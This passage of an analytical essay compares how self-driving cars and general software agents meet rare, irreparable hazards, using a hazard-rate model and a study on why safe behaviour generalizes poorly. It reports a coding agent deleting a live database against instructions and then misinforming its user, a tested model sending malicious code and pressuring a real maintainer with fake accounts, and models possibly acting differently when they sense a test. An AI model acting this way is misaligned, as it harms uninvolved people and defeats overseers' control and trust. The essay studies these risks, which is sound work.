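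Plaut and colleagues list self-driving car crashes alongside bioterrorism and loss of control over AI as irreparable errors. They write that a car "cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later". Since they expect unfamiliar situations to keep arising, they suggest a backup human driver as one example of a mentor.

Endless novelty doesn't by itself mean constant risk. Suppose that hazard $i$ arises at random, on average $\lambda_i$ times per million miles. The chance that a fleet has not yet met it after $M$ million miles is $e^{-\lambda_i M}$, so the fleet meets new hazards at a rate, per million miles, of

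$$N(M) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e^{-\lambda_i M} .$$

If there are 100 driving hazards and each arises on average once in 10 million miles, a new fleet at first encounters new hazards at a rate of 10 per million miles. After 100 million miles, it encounters a new one about once in 2 billion miles. By then, engineers who fix each hazard after it first appears have almost none left to fix.

Suppose instead that the list of hazards is endless, with five times as many for every tenfold drop in frequency. Driving ten times as many miles then only about halves the rate at which new ones appear, so going from 10 million miles to a billion cuts that rate by only a factor of about four. Plaut and colleagues can therefore be right that unfamiliar situations never run out even though, as the engineers say, the risk per mile keeps falling.

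Whether a slow decline is good enough depends on how much harm the rarest hazards do. If each group of hazards ten times rarer than the last were also more than twice as harmful, most of the expected harm would always come from hazards that the fleet had not yet met. Even a bad crash at city speed usually affects only a few people in one place, and an operator can stop the rest of the fleet, so the worst driving hazards are not thousands of times worse than the ordinary ones unless the same fault appears in many cars at once. It is much harder to argue that harm is limited in this way for an agent that can act on computers anywhere.

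### What a general software agent lacks

If an agent based on a language model ruins a project, the model is unharmed, and its developers can study the record and train a better version. Driving has the same advantage, so the learner's survival doesn't distinguish cars from software agents, at least while people can still correct the model.

The designers of a self-driving car also know its task. Waymo chooses the cities and streets where its cars drive, and it can stay out of places with heavy snow until it has tested the cars in those conditions. A general agent gets its task from a user after deployment, so its developers can't list every hazard or test the agent on all of them beforehand.

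Even a complete list of forbidden outcomes might not be enough to make an agent safe. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a teacher that performed tasks safely or one that ignored safety. One agent flew a simulated quadcopter to different destinations. Another, based on the small language model LLaMA-3.2, handled customer records for a business. The agents learned to imitate both teachers about equally easily on the training tasks. On new tasks, they imitated the safe teacher considerably worse than the other one, even though the experimenters had marked which situations were high-risk.

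Slutzky and colleagues' explanation is that safe behaviour can depend on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour without safety requirements. Two destinations a few metres apart normally need almost the same route. But if a forbidden area lies in front of them, the safe route to one may go around the left side and the safe route to the other around the right. They prove that in a simple class of control problems, under certain conditions, a small change in the task can change the best safe behaviour arbitrarily more than it changes the best behaviour without safety requirements.

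The proof concerns linear systems, and LLaMA-3.2 is far weaker than the best current models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown. But the result is a reason to expect that a general agent will learn to do new tasks before it learns to do them safely. A taxi service mostly avoids this problem because its task hardly changes from day to day.

### Two incidents with software agents

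In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a project that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to make no changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. The loss was temporary because the system had kept an earlier copy. Without that copy, the same command would have done permanent damage.

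In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute affected people who had no part in it. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, and the testers had switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. The model sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The test was supposed to imitate the real world but was connected to it, so it could have harmed outsiders in a way that a car crash in a simulator can't.

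These cases show that software agents can affect people and systems outside their task, and that the effects can be permanent unless someone has prepared a way to undo them. The cases do not confirm Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because neither agent was guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, and nothing in the accounts suggests that either acted to learn what would happen.

When the institute later repeated the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person, the model attacked just as often. When asked about the attack separately, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. More knowledge of the hazard would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack. These experiments point to a different problem from that of exploration, where an agent that enters a trap typically doesn't know it is a trap.

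### Data that could separate the two kinds of hazard

For cars, the most useful additional data would be crash rates for each software version, with separate figures for newly opened cities. If driving hazards are fading, later versions should crash less on the same streets, and each new city should start with a lower rate than the last. A count of failures that engineers had never seen before would show whether $N(M)$ is falling quickly or slowly. Even the basic figures are incomplete, and David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system of data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

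For software agents, researchers would first need to count tasks or actions, as they count miles for cars. A list of incidents can't show whether agents are becoming safer if their use is also growing. Each incident report would also need to record whether anyone could undo the damage, whether the agent had received a warning or an instruction against the action, and whether the same failure had happened before.

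If the hazards of general agents resemble those of driving, each new model should cause lasting harm less often, even on tasks unlike any in training, and failures that developers have corrected should not return. If Cohen and colleagues' contrast holds in practice, the rate of lasting harm may fall on familiar tasks but stay level on unfamiliar ones. A level rate alone would not show that exploration caused the harm. To test that, experimenters could take agents that differ only in how strongly they seek information, put them in a sealed environment with hidden traps, and count how many fall in.

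Software agents may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, a problem that crash statistics don't have. In the UK institute's experiments, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate may hold in general, or only when they detect such signs. Counts of attacks in ordinary use, along with the number of tasks, would help to distinguish the two.
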